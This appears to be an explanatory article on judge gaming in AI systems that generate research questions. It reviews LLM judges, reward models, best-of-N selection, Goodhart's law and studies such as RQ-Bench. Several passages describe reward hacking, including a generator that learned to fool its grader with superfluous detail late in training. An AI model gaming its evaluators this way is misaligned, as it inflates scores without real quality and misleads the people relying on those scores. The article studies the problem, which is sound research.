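# Judge gaming in research question generation: when systems learn to sound novel and important to the models or experts who score them

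## What is being scored, by whom, and how a score becomes a target

Research question generation is the use of AI systems, mostly large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it), to propose what scientists might study next. These systems, called generators, can write far more questions than anyone could investigate, so a judge has to sort them. The judge is a person or a second model whose score or preference stands in for each question's real worth. Judge gaming occurs when the judge's scores rise but the questions' worth does not, whether by accident or through cheating.

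### From a gap to a plan

Researchers often use "gap", "question" and "idea" interchangeably. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, had to distinguish the three to build RQ-Bench, a test collection of 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. A gap is something missing from the literature, such as an unsettled disagreement or an untested assumption. A research question opens an investigation without committing to a method or an answer. A research idea is a proposed approach to one or more such questions. A research plan, which comes later, is a detailed proposal of methods and experiments for a goal someone has already set.

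One RQ-Bench question serves as an example. Its background paper describes language models that alternate between written reasoning and actions, such as looking something up, so that each informs the other. Later authors asked, in substance, how such an agent can manage its context (the text it can take into account at once) over a long run of tool calls without its reasoning getting worse. The gap, idea and plan that follow are invented here for illustration. The gap might be that every thought and search result stays in the context, and nobody has shown what this does to reasoning when a task takes two hundred steps instead of five. The idea would be to have the agent summarise its earlier steps at intervals and discard the originals. The plan would be to run the same agent with its full history, with the oldest text cut off, and with summaries, on tasks of ten, fifty and two hundred tool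 calls, count solved tasks and text consumed, and then vary how often the agent summarises.

A judge has more to check at each successive stage of research. A judge can check whether a plan includes a sensible comparison, but can check little about a question beyond its wording and its relation to earlier papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues count this as an advantage, since one can compare two questions without assessing anybody's method. But it also makes a weak question harder to detect, which is why problem formulation (deciding what to study and how to frame it, before choosing any method) is a hard case for judges.

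Papers use the term "research idea" differently. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a title, a research question, motivations, methods and an experiment plan. A judge that prefers one such idea to another may be responding to the experiment plan rather than the question, so findings about ideas do not automatically apply to questions.

### Why a question has no answer key

When someone asks the question about agents and their context, we can't check it as we would check a sum against the right answer or a program against its tests.

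Xin and colleagues base part of their benchmark on citations because the value of many ideas becomes clear only through what other researchers later make of them. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point in calling evaluation a major bottleneck for the field. A research question's worth also depends on what other people do. A rival group may publish the answer next month, or a new kind of model may make the problem disappear. For this reason, Xin and colleagues plan to refresh their benchmark twice a year, and when they compare citations they match papers on similar topics that first appeared within the same three months. Worth is also partly a matter of judgement. A theorist and an engineer who runs agents for a living could rank the context question very differently without either being wrong.

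Sinhahajari and colleagues treat the question the real authors pursued as a reference point rather than an answer key, because the same background papers support many good questions. A generated question can differ from it without failing. From the same paper on reasoning and acting, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 asked whether an agent's written thoughts cause the actions that follow them, and neither that question nor the real authors' question is the single correct one.

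Xin and colleagues use three proxies: peer-review outcomes, citation rates, and the direct choices of experts. In a pilot check on 200 cases, human preferences between the ideas agreed with how the papers fared 84.5% of the time. That is respectable, but the two still disagreed in about one case in six, and the human preferences were themselves only judgments. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses citations as an example of a proxy at two removes, because the citation count stands in for "impact", which itself stands in for the real goal of science.

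### Judges and formats

The most trusted judge is usually a blind expert, a specialist who does not know which candidates came from a machine. In the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues, experts from the matching subfields blindly compared published questions with generated ones in 50 cases. Such judging takes a lot of expert time, which limits how much it can cover. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) evaluated Google's hypothesis-generating system using expert ratings on 11 research goals and an automatic measure on 203.

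A prompted model costs much less and needs no special training. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define the arrangement as giving a language model the item and some context, typically instructions, and treating its output (a score, label, choice or sentence) as the evaluation. They also warn that small changes in the wording of the instructions can change the verdict.

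Adding a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one, leaves less room for this. Sinhahajari and colleagues had their model judges rate each question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness, and whether it addresses a gap. A question earns 0 for non-obviousness if it is the next experiment any reader would suggest, and 3 if it takes an angle that the background papers don't hint at. Off-topic questions score 0 on every criterion. They also told the judges to consider only the background papers supplied and ignore outside knowledge of the field, so "novel" here means new relative to a handful of papers.

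The remaining kind of judge is the trained reward model, which is built only to give each item a numerical score. Xin and colleagues trained theirs on 19,670 pairs of ideas, with one idea in each pair labelled the winner. If r⁺ is the winner's score and r⁻ the loser's, training raises σ(r⁺ − r⁻), the modelled probability that the winner wins, where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between scores matters: equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The pairs came from past review decisions, citations, and synthetic contrasts, which included ideas from strong models paired with ideas from weak ones and verdicts by other model judges. A reward model learns whatever separated the winners from the losers in its pairs, which could be scientific merit or polish.

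Any of these judges can work pointwise, scoring one item alone, or pairwise, choosing the better of two. Gu and colleagues report that models' judgments match people's more closely in pairwise comparison than in scoring. But in tests by Sinhahajari and colleagues, putting the candidates side by side raised the generated questions' win rate over the published ones.

A tournament combines many pairwise verdicts into a ranking, commonly with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The winner of each match takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser was rated higher. *Ideation Arena* (2026) runs such matches between generated ideas, with human experts as judges. One agent system there is rated 177 points above the bare model it runs on, which on the usual chess scale corresponds to winning nearly three matches in four. An Elo rating only measures a candidate against the others in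 its tournament, so the top-rated candidate may still be poor. It therefore matters that experts in the Arena can declare both ideas bad.

### How the score becomes a target

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A judge's score becomes a target as soon as it influences which questions are kept or what the generator writes next.

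A score can become a target even without automated optimization. A researcher writes a prompt for the generator, looks at the scores, rewrites the prompt, and keeps whichever version scored better. Sinhahajari and colleagues wanted broader questions from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they removed some constraining instructions from its prompt. On a scale from 0 to 3, the questions' dependence on their source paper fell from 1.00 to 0.47, as intended, but the judge's originality score also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90. Someone trying to maximize the originality score would have returned to the old prompt and its narrower questions.

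Best-of-N selection automates the choice by having the generator produce N candidates and the judge keep the one it scores highest. This changes which candidate reaches a reader but leaves the generator as it was. Xin and colleagues had models write seven ideas on each of 60 topics and let four judges each pick one.

Some idea-generating systems run an internal tournament and feed the results back into the system. In Google's Co-Scientist, one component writes hypotheses, another ranks them through simulated debates and Elo ratings, a third rewrites the top-ranked ones, and a fourth looks for patterns in the debates and passes them to the rest. Across the 203 research goals, ratings rose from the first tenth of a run to the last. Gottweis and colleagues note that the system did not directly optimise the Elo rating and that the rise emerged from the feedback loops. They interpret the rise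 as improving quality, and laboratory tests did support some of the system's hypotheses. They also caution that the rating is not based on independent ground truth. Ratings would rise if the hypotheses were getting better, but they would also rise if the hypotheses were coming to suit the component that ranks them.

In *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biological research, a model compares hypotheses in pairs on four criteria, one of which combines novelty and testability. Only the four highest-rated hypotheses in each round are tested against patient data. This test can reveal that a highly rated hypothesis is bad, but it can't correct the model's mistake when a good hypothesis is rated too low to be tested.

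Reinforcement learning applies the most pressure because it changes the generator. The generator writes several candidates, the judge scores them, and training adjusts the generator's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trains a model this way to produce ideas for a user's research question, using rewards from a panel of debating models. It lists the risk that a model may learn to game superficial markers of quality as one of the central difficulties. Shahhosseini and colleagues also name reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a reward, as a risk of training models to produce scientific ideas.

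Sometimes ideas are scored by a formula instead of a judge. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) tries to reward novelty where no ground truth exists. The training system retrieves related papers, converts them and the new idea into vectors that represent meaning, and measures the average similarity between the idea and the papers. The lower the similarity, the higher the idea's "innovation score", which ranges from 0 to 10. An idea that scores above 5 receives the full novelty reward, and any other idea receives none. Correct formatting is rewarded separately. The novelty reward doesn't measure quality, so a sound idea and a silly one receive the same amount if both differ enough from the retrieved papers.

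None of these routes requires the generator to represent the judge or aim to fool it. Under best-of-N selection, the candidates can vary at random because the filter alone selects for high scores. The researcher writing the prompt may sincerely believe that the questions are improving. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever features the high-scoring outputs share, whether those features made the questions better or only raised the judge's scores.

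### Picking the best of sixteen

How much harm selection does is partly a matter of arithmetic, which some made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose a question's score is the sum of its worth and its presentation, such as fluency and confident framing. Across the candidates, the two are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for worth and 1 for presentation. The judge responds to worth, but presentation varies more.

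The variances of worth (0.25) and presentation (1) add up to 1.25, so the score has a standard deviation of about 1.12. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning question's expected score is about 1.97 above the mean. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the rule that when a score is true quality plus independent noise, each part contributes to the gain in proportion to its variance. Worth therefore accounts for one fifth of the gain (0.25/1.25), or about 0.39, and presentation for the other 1.58.

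So selection still helps, because the chosen question is better than an average one by about four fifths of a standard deviation of worth. A perfect judge would have gained 0.88, and this rather poor one achieves 45% of that. The 45% is the correlation between score and worth, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the ratio of noise variance to true variance, here 4.

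The score's rise of 1.97 also overstates the gain in quality by a factor of five. A larger pool does not change this ratio. With a thousand candidates, the score rises by about 3.6 and worth by about 0.7. Under these assumptions, however, harder selection never lowers worth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* draws the same conclusion, but notes that true quality eventually fell in its own experiments, so well-behaved noise alone cannot explain the results.

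Real quality falls only if better presentation comes with lower worth. For example, someone could rewrite the question about agents and their context to ask how the interval between summaries affects text consumption on tasks of exactly fifty tool calls. The new version sounds sharper and more testable, but its answer would matter to fewer people. If the candidates that look best tend to be the ones that lost the most worth this way, worth and presentation are negatively correlated. The table uses the same standard deviations as before, again with the best of 16 selected.

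| Correlation of worth and presentation | Change in score | Change in worth | Change in presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.97 | +0.39 | +1.58 |
| −0.5 | +1.53 | 0 | +1.53 |
| −0.8 | +1.18 | −0.39 | +1.58 |

The score rises by more than 1 in every row, so someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect that the last row describes a loss.

Not every judge is exposed to this. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that for normally distributed quantities, if true worth varies more than the judge's error, pushing up the score also pushes up worth, even when worth and error are correlated. In the illustration, the error has four times the variance of worth, so this guarantee does not apply. The risk therefore depends on the pool of questions as well as the judge. Sixteen questions from one generator about one paper may differ little in worth but a lot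 in phrasing, and a judge's errors dominate under those conditions.

Reinforcement learning adds a further danger because it changes the generator and therefore the whole pool of candidates, whereas selection only chooses among existing ones. A generator might at first improve both the worth of its questions and their presentation, then reach a point where it can make them sound better only by making them less worthwhile. If the training judge's score keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls, the result is overoptimisation.

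### Three views

Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in practice. Some think model judges reward the sound of novelty. Sinhahajari and colleagues describe a "novelty mirage", in which model judges favoured generated questions while experts favoured the published ones. Others think a judge with enough information, from a good rubric, the relevant literature or training on real outcomes, tracks worth closely enough to train against. A third group holds that only results can settle what a proposal was worth. The groups disagree about what sways a judge, how informative a verdict of "novel" is, what optimisation does to real quality, and whether experts are harder to mislead than models. The first and third groups both distrust model scores, but the first treats the expert's verdict as the standard that models fail to meet, while the third suspects that experts share the weakness.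 Someone in the second group can accept that an off-the-shelf model with a short prompt judges novelty badly and still maintain that a better-informed judge would stay accurate when systems are trained against it.

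## The view that model judges reward questions that merely sound novel

Two specialists compared a question from Sinhahajari and colleagues, about how an agent should manage its context, with one from GPT-5.5, about whether an agent's written thoughts cause its actions. Without knowing where either question came from, both specialists found the context question less obvious. The model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both chose GPT-5.5's. Sinhahajari and colleagues believe this is the usual pattern. They suggest that model judges may reward the language of research gaps, such as a named limitation or a precise-sounding test, and miss that many such questions are small adjustments to somebody else's paper. If so, training a generator on these judges is risky, because the language of gaps is easy to learn.

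### Rebuilding the authors' questions

Papers seldom state the question that started them, so Sinhahajari and colleagues used language models to reconstruct it. They began with about 200,000 computer science papers from January 2025 to April 2026, took the most-cited tenth of each subfield, and kept only those that had appeared at a conference or in a journal. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 read each citation with the sentences around it and picked out the earlier works that had inspired the paper or competed with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the paper's main idea and contributions. A smaller Gemini model inferred which gaps in the earlier works those contributions filled, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then turned the gaps and contributions into the benchmark's 1,434 questions, about two per paper.

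Human judges checked 50 of these reference questions and found that the source paper addressed every one. This shows only that the paper answers the question, and some of the references read like answers rephrased as questions. One asks how "introducing a controlled bias via a stepwise process reward model" can improve speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check. This gives away most of the method, which the benchmark's own definition of a research question rules out. An expert may well find it less obvious than a question from someone who had never seen the method, but that is weak evidence that it addresses a better problem.

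The generators had much less information. Each of six models received the earlier papers behind a reference question (just one paper in about half the cases), listed the gaps it found, and wrote five questions. The prompt required specific, answerable questions and prohibited themes from outside the supplied text, a rule the human authors did not have to follow.

In one case, the background paper described AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The reference question was how to build tree search into the training of language models so that they get feedback on each step of their reasoning. GPT-5.5's question was what AlphaZero would need to learn strong shogi under the entering-king rule. Both experts preferred the reference question, while both model judges preferred the shogi question. But a generator that followed its prompt could hardly have brought up language models,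 so the experts' preference partly reflects the prompt's limits.

The generators rarely arrived at the authors' question. On a scale of overlap from 0 to 4, where 1 means the same topic but a different question, GPT-5.5's closest attempt averaged 1.33, the highest of the six models. The questions compared below therefore nearly always differ in more than wording.

### Scores alone and side by side

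The judges score each question from 0 to 3 on originality, gap addressing and non-obviousness. An originality score of 0 means the question paraphrases the background, and a 3 means its framing appears nowhere in it. A gap-addressing score of 0 means the question addresses no gap, and a 3 means it addresses a central one. Non-obviousness matters most here because it is the only one of the three criteria that the experts also judged.

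The judge rated questions one at a time in standalone scoring, and rated the reference and a generator's five questions together in side-by-side scoring. Either way, the generator won on a criterion if the best of its five questions scored above the reference. The generator got a combined win if both judges put it ahead, and a combined tie if neither judge put the reference ahead but at least one scored a draw.

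GPT-5.5 was the strongest generator. Its results on non-obviousness, in per cent, were as follows.

| Judge | Standalone: win / tie / loss | Side by side: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5 / 48.4 / 7.1 | 79.3 / 12.4 / 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3 / 49.1 / 7.6 | 53.3 / 39.2 / 7.5 |
| Both combined | 27.2 / 59.1 / 13.7 | 49.1 / 36.8 / 14.1 |

The combined win rate nearly doubled when the judges saw the questions side by side. Sinhahajari and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to break ties in favour of generated questions. Losses hardly changed, which supports their interpretation. However, most of the rise came from Gemini, and DeepSeek's win rate for GPT-5.5 on originality fell from 56.7% to 51.4%.

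The judges did not favour all machine-written questions either. The weakest generator, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, won 20.4% of the combined side-by-side comparisons on non-obviousness and lost 51.9%.

### Five attempts against one

These win rates look damning, but the contest was uneven. Suppose there is no real difference between the reference and the generated questions, and the judge never declares a tie. Each of the six questions is then equally likely to come first. The reference comes first one time in six, and the best of the five generated questions wins the other five times:

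5/6 ≈ 83.3%

Gemini's side-by-side figure of 79.3% is below the 83.3% (five in six) expected by chance. The reference came first alone in 8.3% of cases and tied for first in another 12.4%, for a total of 20.7%. Chance would put it first in one case in six, or 16.7%, which is between 8.3% and 20.7%. A judge with no preference for generated questions could therefore have produced these numbers.

The standalone scores have the same problem. A judge that gave every question a 1 or a 2 with equal odds, regardless of who wrote it, would give all five generated questions a 1 only once in 32 cases. The generator's best question would beat the reference 48.4% of the time (1/2 × 31/32), lose 1.6% of the time (1/2 × 1/32), and tie 50% of the time. It would average 1.97, and the reference 1.5. Gemini's actual results were 44.5% wins and 48.4% ties, with averages of 1.98 and 1.41.

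That closely matches what a judge choosing at random would produce. Gemini could still have had a modest bias, because five questions from one model about one paper tend to resemble each other, which makes five attempts less of an advantage than they are in the example. The references' scores also vary more than in the example, perhaps because a judge that considered a reference off-topic had to give it zero for everything. Even so, the win rates alone cannot establish that the judges favour machine-written questions. Comparing the reference with one generated question chosen at random would be a fairer test.

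### What the experts preferred

The argument therefore depends on the experts' judgments. Sinhahajari and colleagues sampled 50 cases from language processing and machine learning. Two specialists compared each reference with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, using the model judges' definition of non-obviousness.

| Judge | Preferred the reference | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
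| Expert 1 | 39 (78%) | 7 (14%) | 4 (8%) |
| Expert 2 | 28 (56%) | 19 (38%) | 3 (6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 (8%) | 41 (82%) | 5 (10%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 (18%) | 26 (52%) | 15 (30%) |

Experts preferred the reference question to GPT-5.5's by 39 to 7 in the decided cases, and the best-of-five advantage can't explain this because it favors GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 question each expert saw had already beaten four others. Between equally good sources, GPT-5.5 should therefore have won more than half of the decided cases, or about half if the selection was no better than random by the expert's standards.

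The experts' verdicts also change what the judges' results mean. If the questions are equally good, five attempts against one can explain why Gemini chose GPT-5.5's question 41 times. But if the references are less obvious, as the experts thought, a competent judge should have put them first much more often than 4 times in 50. In that case the judges missed the difference, but it is harder to say whether they were rewarding questions for sounding novel or could not tell the questions apart.

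### Narrow questions

One possible answer comes from the experts, who said that many generated questions imitated the structure of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues turned this complaint into a measure called source-boundedness. A question scores 0 if it concerns a broader problem or a new direction, and 3 if it directly studies, tunes or modifies the source paper's contribution. The judges were told to ignore whether the question was good or novel.

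When asked explicitly, the model judges rated GPT-5.5's questions as more source-bound than the references, with averages of 1.17 and 0.47. In standalone scoring, GPT-5.5 won 4.3% of the comparisons and lost 71.7%. Side by side, it lost 85.4%. This is the benchmark's most robust automatic result, because the best-of-five rule again favoured GPT-5.5 by counting only the least source-bound of its five attempts. The judges could evidently recognise a narrow question, but they did not lower its novelty score for being narrow.

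Narrowness in this sense differs from similarity of wording. When Sinhahajari and colleagues compared vectors of the questions and the background papers, the reference questions were slightly closer to the background than the generated questions. A formula that rewards distance from earlier papers would have scored the narrow, generated questions higher.

The revised prompt is the most direct test of the idea that judges reward narrowness. It dropped the demands for specific, answerable questions and the ban on outside themes, which made Gemini's questions broader and addressed the experts' main complaint. Source-boundedness fell to the level of the references, but the judge also scored the questions as less original. Their non-obviousness score dropped from 1.81 to 1.46, and their side-by-side win rate on that criterion fell from 69.7% to 52.2%.

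The lower scores may be deserved, since a prompt that no longer asks for specific and answerable questions may well produce vague ones. To rule this out, an expert would have to compare the old questions with the new ones directly, but the experts in this study compared the new questions only with the references. They agreed that the new questions were broader, but still preferred the references in 62% and 56% of 50 new cases. Gemini preferred the generated question in 50% of these cases and the reference in 22%, while DeepSeek preferred the generated question in 40% and the reference in 38%.

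Broadening the questions thus made the judges favor them less but did not win over the experts. The questions may have remained too narrow, since the judges still rated the reference as less source-bound in 62% to 70% of these pairs. Alternatively, the experts' main objection may have been something other than narrowness.

The case-by-case figures support the second possibility. Sinhahajari and colleagues checked how often the question a model judge rated less source-bound was also the one an expert rated less obvious. In the first test, the two matched 72% to 76% of the time for Expert 1 and 46% to 50% for Expert 2, and they call the agreement strong. In the second test, the match was only 42% to 50%. A rule that always picked the reference, without reading either question, would have matched the two experts 78% and 56% of the time in the first test, and 62% and 56% in the second. The source-boundedness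 verdicts matched the experts less often than this rule in every comparison. Narrowness may explain why experts generally lean towards the references, but it does not predict which question they will prefer in a given pair.

### How much weight fifty comparisons can bear

Expert 1's 39 to 7 split is too lopsided to be luck, but a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided as Expert 2's 28 to 19 about a quarter of the time. The second test is similar, with one clear result (31 to 12) and one that chance could easily produce (28 to 18). All four sets of verdicts lean the same way, but the strength of the finding depends heavily on one expert in each test.

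The two experts gave the same verdict on 60% of the first 50 pairs, while experts and model judges agreed on 22% to 40%. Because both experts usually chose the reference, they would have agreed on about 49% of pairs by chance. Their agreement exceeded chance by about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for the two model judges and 2 to 4 for each pairing of an expert with a model judge. So the experts shared some standard that the models lacked, but only a weak one. The clearest difference between the two groups is how often they chose the reference overall.

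Another worry is that Gemini wrote the reference questions, judged them, and competed as a generator. If it favoured its own phrasing, however, it should have favoured the references. It chose GPT-5.5's question 41 times out of 50, which is more striking given this flaw. Having a model write the references also had an advantage, because the experts could not simply prefer human prose.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. The reference questions come from highly cited papers, and a specialist can still recognise a direction that has since succeeded when the source is hidden. In one pair, the background paper introduced a training method called BOND. The reference question was how to adapt BOND to train small models that handle both text and images, and GPT-5.5's question was how much performance is lost by omitting one of BOND's correction terms. Both experts found the reference less obvious.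 GPT-5.5's question is narrow, but adapting a known method to smaller models does not seem surprising.

The experts may have been responding to quality in general. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, examined papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose reviewers agreed that the novelty was very high or very low. Those verdicts matched the acceptance decision in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty. If experts often mean "better" when they say "less obvious", the RQ-Bench judges still failed to recognise the better question, but this failure would not show that they misjudged novelty in particular.

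### Replies and replications

Liu and Zhai cite RQ-Bench as a critique of model judges but do not rerun it. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and describes studies of this kind, which depend on human annotation, as "small and specific". The paper is mainly concerned with how easily a change of prompt can reverse a novelty verdict, but it also reports a small expert check of its own. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs of ideas, each with one from a leading conference paper and one from a language model, without knowing their sources. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs, including 25 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had not.

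This supports the claim that model judges make real mistakes in favour of generated ideas, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so, because Sternlicht and colleagues picked cases that the judge had got wrong. They also made the comparison one-sided by taking the human ideas from papers in the top tenth of their area and the generated ones from an older model given only the name of a research area.

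The closest thing to a replication comes from outside computer science. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took 5,000 research puzzles from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. Two model judges rated the preprints' hypotheses and machine-written ones separately, on a scale from 1 to 9. For novelty, DeepSeek-R1 gave the machine-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The human hypotheses scored 2% to 4% higher on feasibility and probability of being true, not a significant difference.

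Unlike the RQ-Bench win rates, these averages are not inflated by a best-of-five rule, so they are good evidence that some model judges give machine-written proposals higher novelty scores than human-written ones. They do not show that the judges were wrong. Bao and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of expert ratings, but only of machine-written hypotheses, and the experts knew that a machine had written them. Bao and colleagues therefore treat the gap as a tendency of the judges and draw no conclusion about which hypotheses were more novel. Both judges are also older than those in RQ-Bench.

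The evidence for newer model judges looks better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 machine-generated research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. Averaged over six criteria, including novelty, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra's at 0.59. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.5, the model whose questions the RQ-Bench experts disliked. It judged ten pairs of automatically produced research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, compared with 58% agreement among the experts.

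These two results contradict RQ-Bench less directly than they might seem to, because machines wrote every idea and report tested. A judge that adds a point to everything a machine writes can still agree with experts, since the extra point cancels out when it compares one machine's work with another's. The bias shows only when the pool includes human work. Full ideas and finished reports also give a judge more to check than a bare question does. Still, the results count against the sweeping version of the view, that model judges respond only to style.

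*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some support for using published questions as the standard. It reports that language model agents reach only about 18% of the human level at proposing ideas that match those of human researchers, and that the gap in quality widens where the proposals miss what humans pursued. But the model that matched the most human ideas, Llama 4 Scout, also received the lowest ratings, so resemblance to human research is a poor guide to quality by itself.

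Whole collections of ideas can also be narrow. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) classified ideas by motivation and method, and found that those from language models cluster around bridging existing lines of work and synthesising known methods, while human ideas are more widely spread. Bao and colleagues partly disagree, having found reasoning models' hypotheses as diverse as the authors' own. But a varied collection can still consist of narrow questions, so neither finding settles whether the experts in RQ-Bench were right.

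Yang and Shi (2026) support this view in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, which used hypotheses that could be checked against complete tables of experimental results. Tuning a generator's instructions and workflow to get higher ratings from a model judge raised the judge's ratings for novelty and quality, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by 46% to 68%. This result comes from a single optimised set-up, and a true hypothesis is not necessarily a good question. Yang and Shi also cite Jiang (2026), who found that ideas a judge rated as more novel tended to fare worse in hindsight.

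Some developers already build question generators using only model judges for guidance. *FirstResearch* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that flags a research question for repair if it lacks "boundary language" such as thresholds, phase transitions or failure regimes. When the topic was when an agent should learn a new skill instead of combining old ones, the system asked for the "critical overlap ratio" above which combining skills works worse. Wang's reason for the rule is sensible, because an experiment can refute a claim about a threshold. But the rule also pushes every topic towards one kind of precise-sounding question, even when a threshold isn't what makes the topic interesting.

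A DeepSeek judge gave the system's proposals an average of 4.76 out of 5, against 4.32 for the best competing method. In a separate test, removing the repair step that adds boundary language lowered the score from 4.80 to 4.44. Gemini 2.5 Flash rescored the proposals from the main comparison and ranked the systems in the same order. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because a Gemini model and a DeepSeek model also leaned the same way in RQ-Bench, opposite to both experts. Wang lists the lack of blinded review by domain scientists as a limitation.

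## The view that a well-informed judge is good enough to train against

The model judges in RQ-Bench received only short instructions and, in about half the cases, a single background paper. Two research programmes try to give a judge better information and then train a generator on its verdicts. In one, the judge marks research plans using a rubric taken from a paper that has already solved the problem. In the other, the judge learns from hundreds of thousands of examples of which papers scientists went on to cite.

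Neither programme needs a perfect judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) argue that a grader's scores can be imperfect as long as they push training in the right direction. They compare this to an apprenticeship, in which a supervisor picks out the weak points of a student's plan before anyone runs an experiment. Judging work is also easier than producing it, especially with the answers to hand, just as an examiner with a marking scheme can grade solutions to problems they could never have solved.

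### Marking with hidden answers

Goel and colleagues had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick turn published papers into exercises. The model wrote up to three research goals per paper, each describing the situation the authors had faced and its constraints. It gave each goal 15 rubric items that any valid plan should satisfy and a reference solution summarising what the authors did. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then cut each rubric to ten items and kept the best exercise from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine learning conference papers, and similar collections from medical papers and from preprints in eight other subject areas.

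One goal is to find a way to improve the documentation of software tools so that language models can use them better. Its rubric requires the plan to explore diverse uses of each tool and to compare successive versions of the documentation to decide when to stop revising. Neither requirement appears in the goal, so the generator has to come up with them itself.

The generator, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, receives only the goal. The grader is a copy of the same model whose parameters stay fixed during training, and it also receives the rubric and the reference solution. For each rubric item, the grader lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks. The guidelines require that part to cover the whole item, give specific details, contain no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problems, and fit the rest of the plan. An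 item counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation.

The reward is then:

reward = (rubric items satisfied ÷ total rubric items) − format penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan runs over 750 words or lacks its start and end markers, and 0 otherwise. A 700-word plan that satisfies seven of ten items scores 0.7, while an 800-word plan that satisfies all ten scores 0. Goel and colleagues added the cap because plans grew much longer in their early experiments. A longer plan has more chances to satisfy each item, and model judges tend to favour length. The reasoning that the model writes before the plan doesn't count towards the cap.

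For every goal the generator writes eight plans, and training favours those that score above the average of their group.

### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues then recruited 25 machine learning experts, ranging from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the trained and untrained models on 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes set aside for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. The trained model's plans averaged 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's, on a scale where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes.

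| Criterion | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to a graduate student | 70.0% |
| Addresses the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is good evidence for the optimists. No person scored a plan during training, so the generator could not learn these experts' habits, and the experts still preferred its plans. The gain is moderate, though, and the untrained model's plans were already decent by the experts' standards.

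Goel and colleagues also report that where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 goals to 2. This is much the same finding as the 70% preference. If every expert had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, all three would choose it on about 34 goals in 100 (0.7³) and all three would reject it on about 3 (0.3³). The experts tended to prefer the trained model's plans, but there is little sign that they agreed about which goals it had handled better.

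The two low figures in the table are related. The trained model's plans included more rigorous tests and met more of the stated constraints, but they were also more complicated and somewhat harder to follow. A rubric that lists what a plan must contain encourages this, because on most items a plan gains nothing by leaving something out. Only the guideline about cost and effort discourages added complexity, and the grader applied it badly.

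### Where the training judge went wrong

During training, Goel and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model than the Qwen grader, score plans from successive stages using the same kind of rubric. Claude's scores did not affect the reward, so they could be used to check it.

At first both judges' scores rose. After about step 120 (a step is one update of the generator), Qwen's score kept rising, but Claude's stopped rising with it. Vagueness was the most common fault at the start, and training reduced it. From about step 140, however, Qwen's marks for specificity kept improving without a matching improvement in Claude's. Plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling the grader.

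This is overoptimisation, and the researchers responded by stopping training early. The experts saw plans from step 100, before the two judges' overall scores diverged. Optimists can reasonably call this a success, since a check that took little effort caught the problem and led the researchers to choose a version that people preferred.

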